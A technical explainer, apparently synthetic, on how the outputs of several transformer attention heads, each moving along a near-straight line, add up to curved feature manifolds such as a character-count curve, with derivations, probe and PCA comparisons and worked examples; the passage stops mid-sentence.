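# How the outputs of several attention heads combine into curved representations in transformers

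## What does an attention head write, and when is a representation curved?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. For each token it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers. Its layers update this vector one after another, and the network predicts the next token from the final version. Each layer contains several attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one.

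Researchers have found that the vectors inside a transformer sometimes follow a curve as a quantity in the text grows. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a twisting curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, that tracks the number of characters since the last line break. Several attention heads each contribute what looks like a straight line to this curve. Explaining how straight lines can combine into a curve requires the arithmetic of attention and a definition of "curved" that some representations don't meet.

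### The residual stream and the sum over heads

A tokenizer turns the text into integers, one per token, and the network looks up a vector for each integer, called the token's embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes everything after that as a running sum. The network is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP (a small feed-forward network), and every layer adds its output to the vector at each token position. At any depth, this vector, called the residual stream, equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. A component "reads" from the residual stream when it applies a linear map to it, and "writes" when it adds a vector to it. The stream can have tens of thousands of dimensions in a large model, while a single head often works in 64 or 128.

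A head at token $i$ first has to settle how much each earlier token counts. It maps the vector $x_i$ to a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ and every vector up to that position to a key $k_j = W_K x_j$. The dot product of query and key gives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{n \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_n/\sqrt{d_h})}$$

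Here $d_h$ is the dimension of the head. The weights are never negative and add up to one. The head then maps each $x_j$ to a value $W_V x_j$, averages the values with these weights, and maps the average back to the width of the residual stream with a matrix $W_O$. Since $W_O$ and $W_V$ are both linear, one can multiply them into a single matrix $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, and the head's output becomes

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j .$$

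This formula contains two separate mechanisms. The QK circuit, made of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, sets the weights and so determines where the head attends. The OV circuit, $W_{OV}$, determines what the head writes once it attends there. To separate the two, Elhage and colleagues suggest a thought experiment in which we run the network once, record all the attention weights, then run it again with those weights frozen. In the attention-only networks they studied, the second run is a linear function of the tokens.

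Textbooks usually describe several heads differently. They stack the heads' averaged value vectors $r^1, r^2, \dots$ into one long vector and multiply it by one large output matrix, which makes it look as if the heads mix. They don't. Elhage and colleagues cut the large matrix into one block per head and multiply out:

$$\begin{bmatrix} W_O^1 & W_O^2 & \cdots \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ r^2 \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = W_O^1 r^1 + W_O^2 r^2 + \cdots$$

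So concatenating and projecting gives exactly the same vector as letting each head write on its own and adding the results. Written out in full, the attention layer adds

$$\sum_h \sum_{j \le i} \alpha^h_{ij}\, W^h_{OV}\, x_j$$

to the residual stream at token $i$. With the input to the layer held fixed, removing one head leaves the contributions of all the others unchanged.

The identity is exact, but it doesn't show that $x_j$ has been normalised. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Cirone (2026) take a head's input to be the normalised vector from the layer before, meaning that the network has rescaled each vector by its own size or spread. Elhage and colleagues leave normalisation and constant offsets out of their equations because one can fold them into neighbouring weights, up to a scaling that varies from token to token. The sum over heads holds either way, but normalisation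 means that a head's input is not a strictly linear function of the raw residual stream.

A token with a large attention weight can still contribute little to the output. Cunningham and Cirone split a token's contribution into its weight, the length of its vector after the OV map, and how closely that vector aligns with the final sum. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the first token often receives most of the attention but contributes very little. A token that receives a head's attention by default is called an attention sink.

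The MLP that follows attention works on each token separately. Işık (2026), in *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition*, describes it as a linear map, then a non-linear function such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), then a second linear map whose result the network adds back to the token's vector. The non-linear function lets an MLP bend a straight path without help from attention. Anyone who finds a curve deep in a network therefore has to check whether attention or an MLP produced it.

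### From activations to a feature manifold

Suppose a variable $v$, say a character count, has a known value at every token of some text. For each value, collect the residual-stream vectors of all tokens with that value, at one chosen layer, and average them:

$$\mu(v) = \frac{1}{|S_v|}\sum_{i \in S_v} x_i$$

where $S_v$ is the set of those tokens. The vectors $\mu(v)$, taken over all values, make up the feature manifold of the variable. For a single number this is a curve, or more strictly a string of points that one joins up into a curve. Gurnee and colleagues computed 150 such averages for character counts. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, used the same recipe on three open models for bracket depth, code indentation, table position and the size of numbers.

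Each vector carries information about the word's meaning, the topic and much else besides the variable. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) states the assumption that lets averaging isolate the variable's contribution. It assumes that the vector is a sum $x = \phi(v) + \eta(\xi)$, where $\phi(v)$ depends only on the variable and $\eta(\xi)$ on everything else, and that the two terms are statistically independent. The average of $\eta$ is then the same at every $v$, so the average vector $\mu(v)$ equals $\phi(v)$ plus a constant.

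Real text satisfies the independence condition only roughly. A count of 140 can occur only in a line at least 140 characters long, so the average for that count also includes whatever the network stores there about long lines.

Averages also hide how widely tokens are scattered. Bassi and Tomar point out that their method describes the centres of the groups, and that individual tokens need not lie near a tidy path of centres. If a group has two separate clusters, for example, its centre lies in the empty space between them. In mathematics, "manifold" has a strict definition involving smoothness, but Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe the term as partly a convention and partly a hope. In practice they mean a curved, low-dimensional structure on which the vectors appear to lie.

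### Straight lines, half circles and the dimensions they occupy

A feature manifold has two dimensions in the sense of two different numbers. Its intrinsic dimension is how many coordinates one needs to say where on it a point lies. For a count that is one. Its occupied dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all of it. Modell gives the general pattern: an interval of values becomes a curve, a circle of values a loop and a rectangle of values a sheet, and each may bend through more dimensions than its intrinsic dimension requires. (Strictly, a variable can also be present more or less strongly. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) Chris Olah describes each point on the manifold as one setting on a ray, which shrinks to zero as the feature fades. The intrinsic dimension of one leaves this strength out.)

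The simplest case is a straight line,

$$\mu(v) = a + g(v)\,u,$$

with a fixed starting point $a$, a fixed direction $u$ and an ordinary function $g$ that says how far along the line each value sits. The spacing may be as uneven as one likes. If $g$ rises quickly at first and then flattens out, the points bunch up at one end, but they stay on the line. A representation is straight exactly when every difference $\mu(v) - \mu(v')$ is a multiple of a single vector, and its occupied dimension is then one.

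For a half circle, take two perpendicular directions $u$ and $w$ of length one and let an angle $\theta$ run from 0 to $\pi$ as the variable goes from its lowest to its highest value:

$$\mu(\theta) = a + \cos\theta\; u + \sin\theta\; w .$$

One number still determines a point's position, so the intrinsic dimension is one, but the points do not lie on a line, and the occupied dimension is two. The midpoint between the two ends is $a$, the centre of the circle, which does not represent any value of the variable.

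Curvature measures how fast a path's direction turns per unit of distance. It is zero on a line and $1/r$ on a circle of radius $r$. For a finite sequence of points, one can measure the angle between each step and the next. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) builds a measure from successive steps in this way for a path that runs from word to word through a story. On a feature manifold, each step instead goes from one value of the variable to the next, wherever those values occur in the text. Errors in the averages make this path zigzag and inflate the angles, which is one reason to count dimensions as well.

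Researchers usually count them with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. They report how many components they need to reach a chosen share of the total variance. Gurnee and colleagues needed six to reach 95 percent for the character count, while Bassi and Tomar used a threshold of 90 percent. The choice of threshold matters because a gently bent curve can reach it with one component.

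A plot of the leading components can also be misleading. Earlier work had shown the days of the week and the months of the year as rings in two dimensions. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) added a third component for Mistral 7B, an open model, and found that the rings weave up and down.

### Decodable with a linear map, but not on a line

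A probe is a simple model fitted to predict a variable from a network's vector $x$. A linear regression probe uses a direction $w$ and an offset $b$, chosen so that $w \cdot x + b$ is close to the variable, and its $R^2$ is the share of the variable's variance that it predicts. A classification probe has one direction for each value and picks the value with the highest score. A poor result may only mean that the experimenter chose the wrong variable. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes told white stones from black with 62 to 75 percent accuracy, but "mine" from "yours" with 99 percent.

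It is just as easy to read too much into a good result. If a linear probe recovers the count, that does not show that the count lies along a line. The table gives results calculated directly for four ideal paths, with evenly spaced values and no noise.

| Path | Intrinsic dimension | Occupied dimension | Variance on first component | $R^2$ of best linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
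| Quarter circle | 1 | 2 | 96% | 0.999 |
| Half circle | 1 | 2 | 84% | 0.986 |
| Full circle | 1 | 2 | 50% | 0.61 |

The half circle passes the probe test almost perfectly. The probe uses only the $\cos\theta$ coordinate, which falls steadily from one end of the arc to the other, and ignores the $\sin\theta$ coordinate, which makes the path bend. If the values are spaced so that $\cos\theta$ changes in exact proportion to them, the probe has no error. Modell and colleagues make this point in general form. Gurnee and colleagues report an $R^2$ of 0.985 for the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku and warn against concluding that the count sits on a single line. That score can hardly distinguish a line from a curve, since a plain half circle would score about the same.

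Llama 2-7b, another open model from Meta, represents dates in a similar way. A linear probe can estimate the year a song, film or book came out, but Modell finds that the vectors follow a curve. Other linear probes can recover other functions of the year from these vectors, such as its decade.

Classification probes can also work on curved representations. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) notes that values can be separable on a curved manifold, but the probe directions then rotate as the value changes, so no single direction works for all values.

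Part of the confusion comes from the phrase "linear representation". Anthropic concedes that its own earlier definition combined two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they add and scale as vectors do. A curve can satisfy the second claim without satisfying the first. Lee and colleagues list circular and spiral representations, including those of days of the week and the numbers in two-digit sums, as counterexamples to the strong hypothesis that every feature is a single direction, but these examples are not evidence that vectors fail to add.

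Sparse features offer another way to describe the same curve. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rebuild a model's vectors from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each feature has an encoder, which works like a probe that outputs zero below a threshold, and a decoder, which is the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction. No single direction can follow a curve, so a dictionary may cover the curve with several features that each respond to a limited range of values and overlap with their neighbours. Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling. They also describe an alternative in which a small, fixed group of features spans the flat space containing the curve, and all of them stay active along the whole curve.

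None of these tools shows that the network uses what they detect. To test this, experimenters remove part of a vector (ablation) or replace it with the corresponding part from another value's vector (patching), and check whether the predictions change.

### The curve as a sum of paths

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Apply that to the residual stream just after the first attention layer, using the same tokens for every term, and the feature manifold splits up exactly:

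$$\mu(v) = \bar e(v) + \sum_h \bar o^h(v)$$

Here $\bar e(v)$ is the average embedding of the tokens with value $v$, and $\bar o^h(v)$ is the average output of head $h$ at those tokens. Constant offsets, if the layer has any, only shift the whole curve. In deeper layers, the sum also includes a term for each additional head and MLP. Each head's average output traces a path as $v$ changes, and adding these paths at each value gives the curve. The addition also works in a PCA plot if all the heads share the same axes, because projecting onto those axes is linear. A head whose average output is the same at every count shifts the whole curve without changing its shape, so a head can bend the curve only if its output changes with the count.

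## In what sense is a single head's output linear?

As a count grows, a head's average output moves along a path. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues found several heads whose paths are almost straight. "Linear" can mean three different things here. Every head is linear in the sense that it averages vectors and multiplies them by a matrix, but this doesn't guarantee a straight path.

### Three meanings of "linear"

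Let $y_j = W_{OV}\,x_j$ be the vector that token $j$ supplies to a head once the OV circuit has transformed it, and call these vectors the head's sources. As a variable $v$ changes, the head's output is

$$o(v) = \sum_j \alpha_j(v)\, y_j(v) .$$

Every head's output is linear in the sources if the attention weights $\alpha_j$ stay fixed, as in the thought experiment by Elhage and colleagues.

It is a stronger claim that the output stays on one straight line as the variable changes:

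$$o(v) = b + r(v)\, d .$$

This is the same formula as for a straight feature manifold, applied to one head. The direction $d$ is the head's write direction, and $r$ is its response function, which can have any shape. A head like this has a one-dimensional output.

An even stronger claim is that the output is proportional to the variable if we ignore the offset, so $r(v) = cv$ for some constant $c$. Equal steps in the count then produce equal steps along the line.

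Gurnee and colleagues describe a toy model that satisfies all three claims. By default, the head puts all its attention on the previous newline, whose source is the zero vector. Each token since the newline takes a fixed share $\alpha$ of that attention, and its source is $\ell_j d$, where $\ell_j$ is the token's length in characters. The output is $\alpha \sum_j \ell_j\, d$, which is $\alpha$ times the character count, along $d$. With $\alpha = 0.02$, the head writes $0.6\,d$ after 30 characters and $1.2\,d$ after 60. The scheme stops working after $1/\alpha$ tokens, here 50, when no attention is left on the newline.

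In a real head, the weights depend on the same vectors that the head averages, so they change with the input, and even the first claim no longer describes how the output responds to the input. *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2022) works through the algebra. If one adds a change $P$ to the inputs $X$, the new attention scores are the scores of $X$ plus the scores of $P$ plus two cross terms that multiply $X$ by $P$. A linear operation would produce no cross terms. Softmax then adds another non-linearity.

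They also altered images in small, equal steps along a fixed direction and tracked the vector in the network's next-to-last layer. This vector moved along a nearly straight path in ResNet50, a convolutional network without attention, but turned sharply during the first steps in two vision transformers. These results are for whole networks, though. In the one transformer whose components they compared with ResNet50's, the activation functions contributed more to the bending than attention did.

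### The output is a weighted average

Attention weights are nonnegative and sum to one, so a head's output lies inside the convex hull of its sources, the smallest convex region that contains them. This region is a line segment for two sources and a triangle for three, unless the three lie on a line. The hull of $n$ sources has at most $n-1$ dimensions, and no choice of queries and keys can move the output outside it. *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms* (O'Desky, 2026) builds this property into a formal definition of attention.

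If all the sources lie in some flat subspace, the output stays in it too. *LimiX-2M* (2026) uses this fact to analyse a transformer built for tables of data, where the inputs to one layer all lie in a plane. The argument is easiest to see with a line. Suppose every source has the form $y_j = c + z_j\, p$, with a fixed vector $c$, a fixed direction $p$ and a number $z_j$ that differs from token to token. Then

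$$o = \sum_j \alpha_j\,(c + z_j\, p) = c + \Big(\sum_j \alpha_j z_j\Big)\, p ,$$

because $c$ appears with a total weight of exactly one. The output is on the same line as the sources, at the weighted average of their positions. So a head with collinear sources always has a one-dimensional output, whatever its attention pattern.

This condition applies to the sources $y_j$, which the OV circuit has already transformed. The original vectors $x_j$ need not be collinear. For example, tokens differ in meaning, spelling and grammatical role, but an OV circuit that responds only to token length would still map them all onto one line.

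### Two sources give a line segment

With two sources the formula becomes

$$o(v) = a(v)\, y_1 + \big(1 - a(v)\big)\, y_2 = y_2 + a(v)\,(y_1 - y_2),$$

where $a(v)$ is the attention weight on $y_1$. If the sources themselves don't change, the output moves along the segment between them. The write direction is $y_1 - y_2$ and the response function is $a(v)$. All the non-linearity of softmax goes into $a(v)$, which affects where on the segment the output sits but can't push it off the segment.

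If the attention scores of the two sources are $s$ and $0$, the weight on $y_1$ is $1/(1+e^{-s})$. As $s$ goes from $-4$ to $4$ in steps of two, the weight is 0.02, 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98. The output crosses most of the segment in the two middle steps and only about a tenth of it in each of the outer two. It is one-dimensional, but its position on the segment is not proportional to $s$. If the weight rises and later falls again, the output retraces part of the segment, so two different values of the variable give the same output.

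Response functions can be more complex than this S-shape. *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (2025) proves that a single head, given a suitable linear transformation of its input, can approximate truncated linear functions, which rise in a straight line between a lower and an upper limit and are flat outside them. The construction uses many closely spaced interpolation points and directs attention to the one nearest the desired value.

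A line of text has more than two tokens, of course. One can still split any head's output exactly into the part from the newline and the part from everything else:

$$o = a\, y_{\text{nl}} + (1-a)\, m, \qquad m = \sum_{j \neq \text{nl}} \frac{\alpha_j}{1-a}\; y_j .$$

Here $y_{\text{nl}}$ is the newline's source, $a$ is its weight, and $m$ is the weighted average of all the other sources. In the first layer, the newline's source is always the same if the network adds no position vector to the newline's embedding. But $m$ depends on which words the line contains, so on a single text the output deviates from the segment.

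Averaging over many texts can restore the straight line. If the expected value of $m$ is the same at every count and for every value of $a$, the average output lies exactly on the segment between $y_{\text{nl}}$ and that expected value. If the expected value changes with the count, for instance because the head attends more to a different kind of token further into the line, the path can bend. The assumption that a head has two effective sources therefore has to be checked for each head.

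Averaging over texts can also misrepresent the shape of a head's output. If a head writes along one direction in prose and another in code, and its response functions for the two have different shapes, its average output can follow a curve even though its output on each text follows a straight line. Conversely, paths that bend in opposite directions can average out to a straight line, so a straight average path doesn't prove that the head writes along a straight line on each text.

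The two-source formula also applies to attention sinks. Cunningham and Cirone found that the value vectors of a text's first token, a common sink, tend to point the opposite way from those of other tokens. The segment between two opposed vectors passes close to zero, so the head's output is nearly zero at some division of attention. They also report a convex relationship between the sink's share of attention and the length of the head's output vector. A head with two fixed sources would always show this relationship, because the distance from zero to a point moving steadily along a straight line is a convex function.

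### Three sources can give a curve

Gurnee and colleagues argue that a single head's output is "fundamentally constrained by the curvature already present" in its inputs, because it is a linear combination of them. They conclude that, where MLPs don't contribute, a strongly curved representation needs several heads. This is true for collinear sources and for heads whose output effectively combines two fixed sources, but not for attention heads in general.

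Take three fixed sources at the points $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(2,0)$, and let their attention scores be $0$, $s + \ln 2$ and $2s$. A head can produce these scores with a two-dimensional query $(s, 1)$ and the keys $(0,0)$, $(1, \ln 2)$ and $(2,0)$, if one scales the query up to offset the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$. Softmax exponentiates the scores, which gives $1$, $2e^s$ and $e^{2s}$, and divides by their sum, which is $(1+e^s)^2$. With

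$$t = \frac{e^s}{1+e^s}$$

the three attention weights come out as $(1-t)^2$, $2t(1-t)$ and $t^2$. The output is then

$$o = 2t(1-t)\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} + t^2\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2t\\ 2t(1-t)\end{pmatrix}.$$

As $s$ increases from very negative to very positive, $t$ increases from 0 to 1, and the output traces a parabola that starts near $(0,0)$, peaks at $(1, \tfrac12)$ and comes down towards $(2,0)$. For any fixed weights the output is linear in the sources, but it does not stay on a line as $s$ changes.

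None of the three sources moves in this example. Only the query changes, and it changes along a straight line, so the head has not copied the bend from a curve that its inputs were already tracing. The sources do have to be non-collinear, and if one reads "the curvature already present" in that weak sense, the statement survives. But then it limits only the region the output can reach. How the output bends inside that region depends on the QK circuit, as one can see by keeping the same three sources and changing the constant in the middle score:

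| Score of the middle source | Height of the path at its midpoint | Shape of the path |
|---|---|---|
| $s - 10$ | 0.00 | Almost exactly a straight line |
| $s + \tfrac12 \ln 2$ | 0.41 | A quarter circle |
| $s + \ln 2$ | 0.50 | A parabola |
| $s + 5$ | 0.99 | Nearly the two upper sides of the triangle |

As the first row shows, a head can have non-collinear sources and still write along a straight line, because it never attends to the source that would move its output off that line.

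More sources allow more complicated curves. With $n+1$ of them, numbered from $k=0$ to $k=n$, and scores $ks + \ln\binom{n}{k}$, the attention weights are the binomial probabilities $\binom{n}{k}\,t^k(1-t)^{n-k}$. As $s$ varies, the weighted average of the sources traces a Bézier curve. By a theorem of Bernstein's, with enough sources placed along any continuous curve, the output follows that curve as closely as desired. So a single head could, in principle, trace a count curve on its own, as far as the number of dimensions it can write in allows.

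The construction needs several sources at fixed positions in every line, but few tokens in ordinary prose recur that reliably. The newline is one that does. It is therefore plausible, though not proven, that many counting heads behave as though they had two sources.

Heads in later layers can also produce a curve while their attention weights stay fixed. If a head attends entirely to one token whose own source $y(v)$ already follows a curve, the head outputs $y(v)$. With fixed weights, the head can only pass on a linear image of the curve it reads, which may be flattened into a line. It can't bend a line into a curve. The statement by Gurnee and colleagues applies directly to this case, and they use it to explain why second-layer heads in Haiku write more curved outputs than first-layer heads.

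### Why the rank limit doesn't explain straight outputs

A head that works in 64 dimensions can write to at most 64 dimensions of the residual stream, because the rank of its OV matrix, $W_{OV}$, is at most 64. This limit is too loose to explain why a head's output would be one-dimensional.

The rank limit is only an upper bound. It makes a head's output low-dimensional compared with a residual stream of several thousand dimensions, but it gives no reason to expect that output to be one-dimensional. A 64-dimensional head has far more dimensions than the two needed for the parabola or the six main dimensions of the character-count curve in Haiku.

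On the QK side of attention, heads can use far fewer dimensions than their weights make available. In *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*, Lee (2026) ran five open models, from GPT-2 to Mistral-7B, on 256-token passages from five older texts. For each head, Lee arranged the scores between all pairs of tokens in a matrix, subtracted the mean of each row, and counted the components needed to explain 90 percent of the variance. The median was 2 in GPT-2 and between 8 and 11 in the other models. The learned matrix $W_Q^{\top}W_K$, which produces the scores, needed 38 to 75 components to reach the same threshold. O'Desky likewise finds that the query-key matrices of trained models generally have a large effective rank.

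The weights allow many directions, but a given passage uses only a few of them. Lee attributes this to the vectors entering the head, which already lie near a low-dimensional surface when the input is ordinary language. The same might be true of head outputs, but these results don't establish it because they concern attention scores. Lee lists the error in the output as an open question because that error also depends on the value vectors.

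### How many dimensions do attention outputs use?

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) come closest to a general measurement of attention outputs in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*. They collected ten million output vectors for each type of component and computed an effective rank, which equals $N$ if the variation is spread evenly over $N$ directions and is lower if some directions dominate. Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60 percent of the full width, compared with about 90 percent for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The pattern held across layers, datasets and several model families. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, keeping only the strongest 39 percent of directions in the attention output recovered more than 99 percent of the performance lost by deleting that output.

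These figures describe whole attention layers, with the outputs of all heads added together. Llama-3.1-8B has a width of 4,096, so 60 percent is roughly 2,450 dimensions. Each layer has 32 heads, so if every head wrote along a single line on all text, the layer's output could occupy at most 32 dimensions. Heads in general must therefore write in many directions. Only particular heads can have a one-dimensional output, and only with respect to a particular variable, after averaging over everything else in the text.

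*ReasonCACHE* (2026) examines the value vectors of individual heads before each head averages them, but only in a model's final layer. Most heads needed fewer than half of their 128 dimensions to capture 90 percent of the variance. A weighted average of vectors in a subspace stays in that subspace, so a head's output should be confined to about the same extent, though that could still leave it nearly 64 dimensions.

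*Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) reports low dimensions in every layer of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with queries and keys slightly lower than values. It presents this as evidence about attention outputs, although it measures the queries, keys and values that go into them. It also uses a different measure from Wang and colleagues, the stable rank, which divides the sum of the squared strengths of all directions by the square of the strongest. With one strong direction and 99 others each a tenth as strong, the stable rank is about 2, while the effective rank that Wang and colleagues use is about 88. A low stable rank may only mean that one direction is much stronger than the others, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly.

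*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that, in Llama-3.1 8B, Falcon-3 10B and OLMo-2 7B, a linear formula can reconstruct a head's queries, keys and values from those of a few other heads, and that the fit improves with more heads. This reveals a lot of overlap between heads. However, every head in a layer computes its queries, keys and values from the same vectors by linear maps, before softmax, so the result isn't evidence about whether a fixed linear map could replace the attention step itself.

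For that question there is a mathematical answer when the scores are small. *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (2026) expands softmax around the point where all scores are zero. If the scores of $n$ tokens are $\tau x_1, \dots, \tau x_n$ for a small number $\tau$, the weight on token $j$ is

$$\frac1n + \frac{\tau}{n}\,(x_j - \bar x) + O(\tau^2),$$

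where $\bar x$ is the mean of the $x_i$. Near uniform attention, then, each weight changes almost in proportion to the scores. If the scores are themselves proportional to the variable and the sources stay fixed, the output moves in nearly equal steps along a line, and this is so for any number of sources in any position.

The approximation is accurate only when the difference between scores is small. For two tokens with scores $s$ and $0$, it replaces the true weight $1/(1+e^{-s})$ with $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{s}{4}$. At $s = 0.5$ the two agree to within 0.003. At $s = 2$ the true weight is 0.88 and the approximation gives 1. At $s = 4$ it gives 1.5, which is not a possible attention weight. A head that puts 98 percent of its attention on a newline and later moves nearly all of it elsewhere crosses the whole S-shaped curve of the true weight, from one flat end to the other. No single linear function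 of the scores describes that change, even though the output stays on a straight line when there are two fixed sources.

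## How can straight-line outputs add up to a curve?

Suppose that $H$ heads each have a one-dimensional output as some variable $t$ grows, such as the number of tokens since the last newline. Head $h$ has write direction $u_h$ and response function $a_h(t)$. If we put everything that doesn't change with $t$ into one vector $b$, the sum is

$$x(t) = b + \sum_{h=1}^{H} a_h(t)\, u_h .$$

Each term stays on its own line. Whether the sum also stays on a line depends on how the response functions are related.

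### The condition for a straight sum

Assume that the write directions are linearly independent, so that none of them is a combination of the others. Then $x(t)$ is straight exactly when all the response functions are affine functions of one common function $g$:

$$a_h(t) = c_h + m_h\, g(t) \quad \text{for every head } h,$$

with constants $c_h$ and $m_h$. If the responses have this form, substituting them into the sum gives

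$$x(t) = \Big(b + \sum_h c_h u_h\Big) + g(t) \sum_h m_h u_h ,$$

which is a fixed point plus $g(t)$ times a fixed direction.

For the converse, suppose the path is straight, so $x(t) = p + g(t)\, d$ for some point $p$ and direction $d$. Pick a reference value $t_0$ and subtract:

$$\sum_h \big(a_h(t) - a_h(t_0)\big)\, u_h = \big(g(t) - g(t_0)\big)\, d .$$

If the path never moves, independence forces every response to be constant, and the condition holds trivially. If it does move, this equation shows that $d$ is itself a combination of the write directions, $d = \sum_h m_h u_h$. Independent vectors allow only one set of coefficients, so the coefficients on the two sides must match:

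$$a_h(t) = a_h(t_0) + m_h\,\big(g(t) - g(t_0)\big),$$

which is the required form.

One can test the condition on a real model by plotting the heads' responses against each other in pairs, leaving out heads whose response is constant. The sum is straight if every plot is a straight line, and curved if even one is bent.

The converse holds only if the heads write in linearly independent directions. If all the heads write along the same direction, their sum is straight whatever their responses are. If three heads write in a common plane, their sum can trace a curve in that plane, or their bends can cancel and leave a straight line.

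In the formula, $x(t) - b$ is a combination of $H$ vectors, so $H$ one-dimensional heads can fill at most $H$ dimensions. They fill fewer if the write directions are dependent, or if one response is an affine combination of the others. Gurnee and colleagues identify five counting heads in Haiku's first layer. If each wrote along exactly one line, their sum could fill at most five of the six main dimensions found deeper in the network, and something else would have to supply the sixth.

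### An example with three heads

Take three heads whose write directions are perpendicular and have length one, and use these directions as the $x$, $y$ and $z$ axes. The first head's response rises evenly from 0 to 1 over tokens 0 to 4 and then stays at 1. The second does the same over tokens 4 to 8, and the third over tokens 8 to 12. With $b = 0$, the sum moves as follows:

| Tokens since newline | Position $(x, y, z)$ | Distance travelled | Distance from start | $4(x+y+z)$ |
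|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 4 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1.00 | 4 |
| 6 | (1, 0.5, 0) | 1.5 | 1.12 | 6 |
| 8 | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 8 |
| 10 | (1, 1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 1.50 | 10 |
| 12 | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1.73 | 12 |

The path follows three edges of a cube and makes two right-angle turns. Its length is 3, but its ends are only $\sqrt 3 \approx 1.73$ apart. Each turn is 0.82 from the straight line between the ends.

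A linear probe still recovers the token count without error, as the last column shows, because the three ramps add up to $t/4$. In general, a probe with direction $w$ computes $\sum_h a_h(t)\,(w \cdot u_h)$ plus a constant, and if the write directions are independent, one can choose $w$ to give the responses any weights. A linear probe can therefore recover the count exactly whenever the count is an affine combination of the responses, however sharply the path turns.

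PCA makes the path look less bent than it is. If the counts are spread evenly from 0 to 12, the first component explains 10/13 of the variance, or 77 percent, and the other two explain 15 and 8 percent. The first two components together pass a 90 percent threshold, although the path spans three dimensions. The first component points along $(1, 2, 1)$, while the perfect probe points along $(1, 1, 1)$, so the direction of greatest variance isn't the best direction for reading the count.

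If all three heads instead rise together from token 0 to token 12, every response is $t/12$, and the path runs straight along the diagonal of the cube. The path would also be straight if all three rose together between tokens 4 and 8, but the outputs would not change before token 4 or after token 8, so the counts from 0 to 4 would all look alike.

If we restore the staggered timing and give the heads the same direction $u$, the sum becomes $\tfrac{t}{4}\,u$, which is straight again. Its endpoints are now 3 apart, because all the movement is in one direction.

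Partial versions of the two changes straighten the path partly:

| Timing of the ramps | Write directions | Length of path | Distance between ends | Greatest distance from the straight line between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4, 4–8, 8–12 | Perpendicular | 3 | 1.73 | 0.82 |
| 0–8, 2–10, 4–12 | Perpendicular | 2.07 | 1.73 | 0.35 |
| All 0–12 | Perpendicular | 1.73 | 1.73 | 0 |
| 0–4, 4–8, 8–12 | 60° apart | 3 | 2.45 | 0.58 |
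| 0–4, 4–8, 8–12 | Identical | 3 | 3 | 0 |

In the second row, no linear probe recovers the count exactly. Each ramp has kinks where the others have none, so no combination of them is a linear function of $t$. The exact readout in the original example depends on each ramp starting where the previous one stops.

The directions can also point away from each other. If the three lie in a plane, 120° apart, they add up to zero. The staggered path is then an equilateral triangle that ends where it began, so a count of 12 has the same vector as a count of 0.

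The outputs of real heads are at best almost one-dimensional. If each of the three outputs deviates from its line by at most 0.05, their sum deviates by at most 0.15 from the path it would follow if they were exactly straight. That is too little to explain a bend of 0.82, but it could explain a bend of 0.1. A slight curve in the sum might therefore come from small curves in the individual outputs, so one has to compare the bend with their combined deviation before attributing it to staggering.

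### Where the non-linearity lies

Adding vectors is linear, so it can't produce a curve by itself. If every response were an affine function of $t$, then $t$ would serve as the common function $g$, and the sum would be straight for any number of heads and any choice of directions. The curve must come from the response functions. In a head with two fixed sources, the response is an attention weight, so the curve comes from softmax.

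The rate of change of the sum shows how this works:

$$x'(t) = \sum_h a_h'(t)\, u_h .$$

At each point, the path's direction is a sum of the heads' write directions, weighted by how fast each head's response is changing. A head whose response has levelled off still contributes to the position but no longer affects the direction. The path turns when one head's response levels off and another's starts to rise.

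O'Desky writes the softmax weights as the gradient of $\log(e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_k})$ with respect to the scores, and uses this function's second derivatives to prove that it is convex. These derivatives also give the rate at which each weight changes with the scores. For two sources, the weight $a$ changes at a rate of $a(1-a)$ per unit of score. This rate is close to zero when $a$ is near 0 or 1, so the response saturates at both ends even if the score rises steadily with $t$.

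With two such heads one can write down the curve exactly. Let

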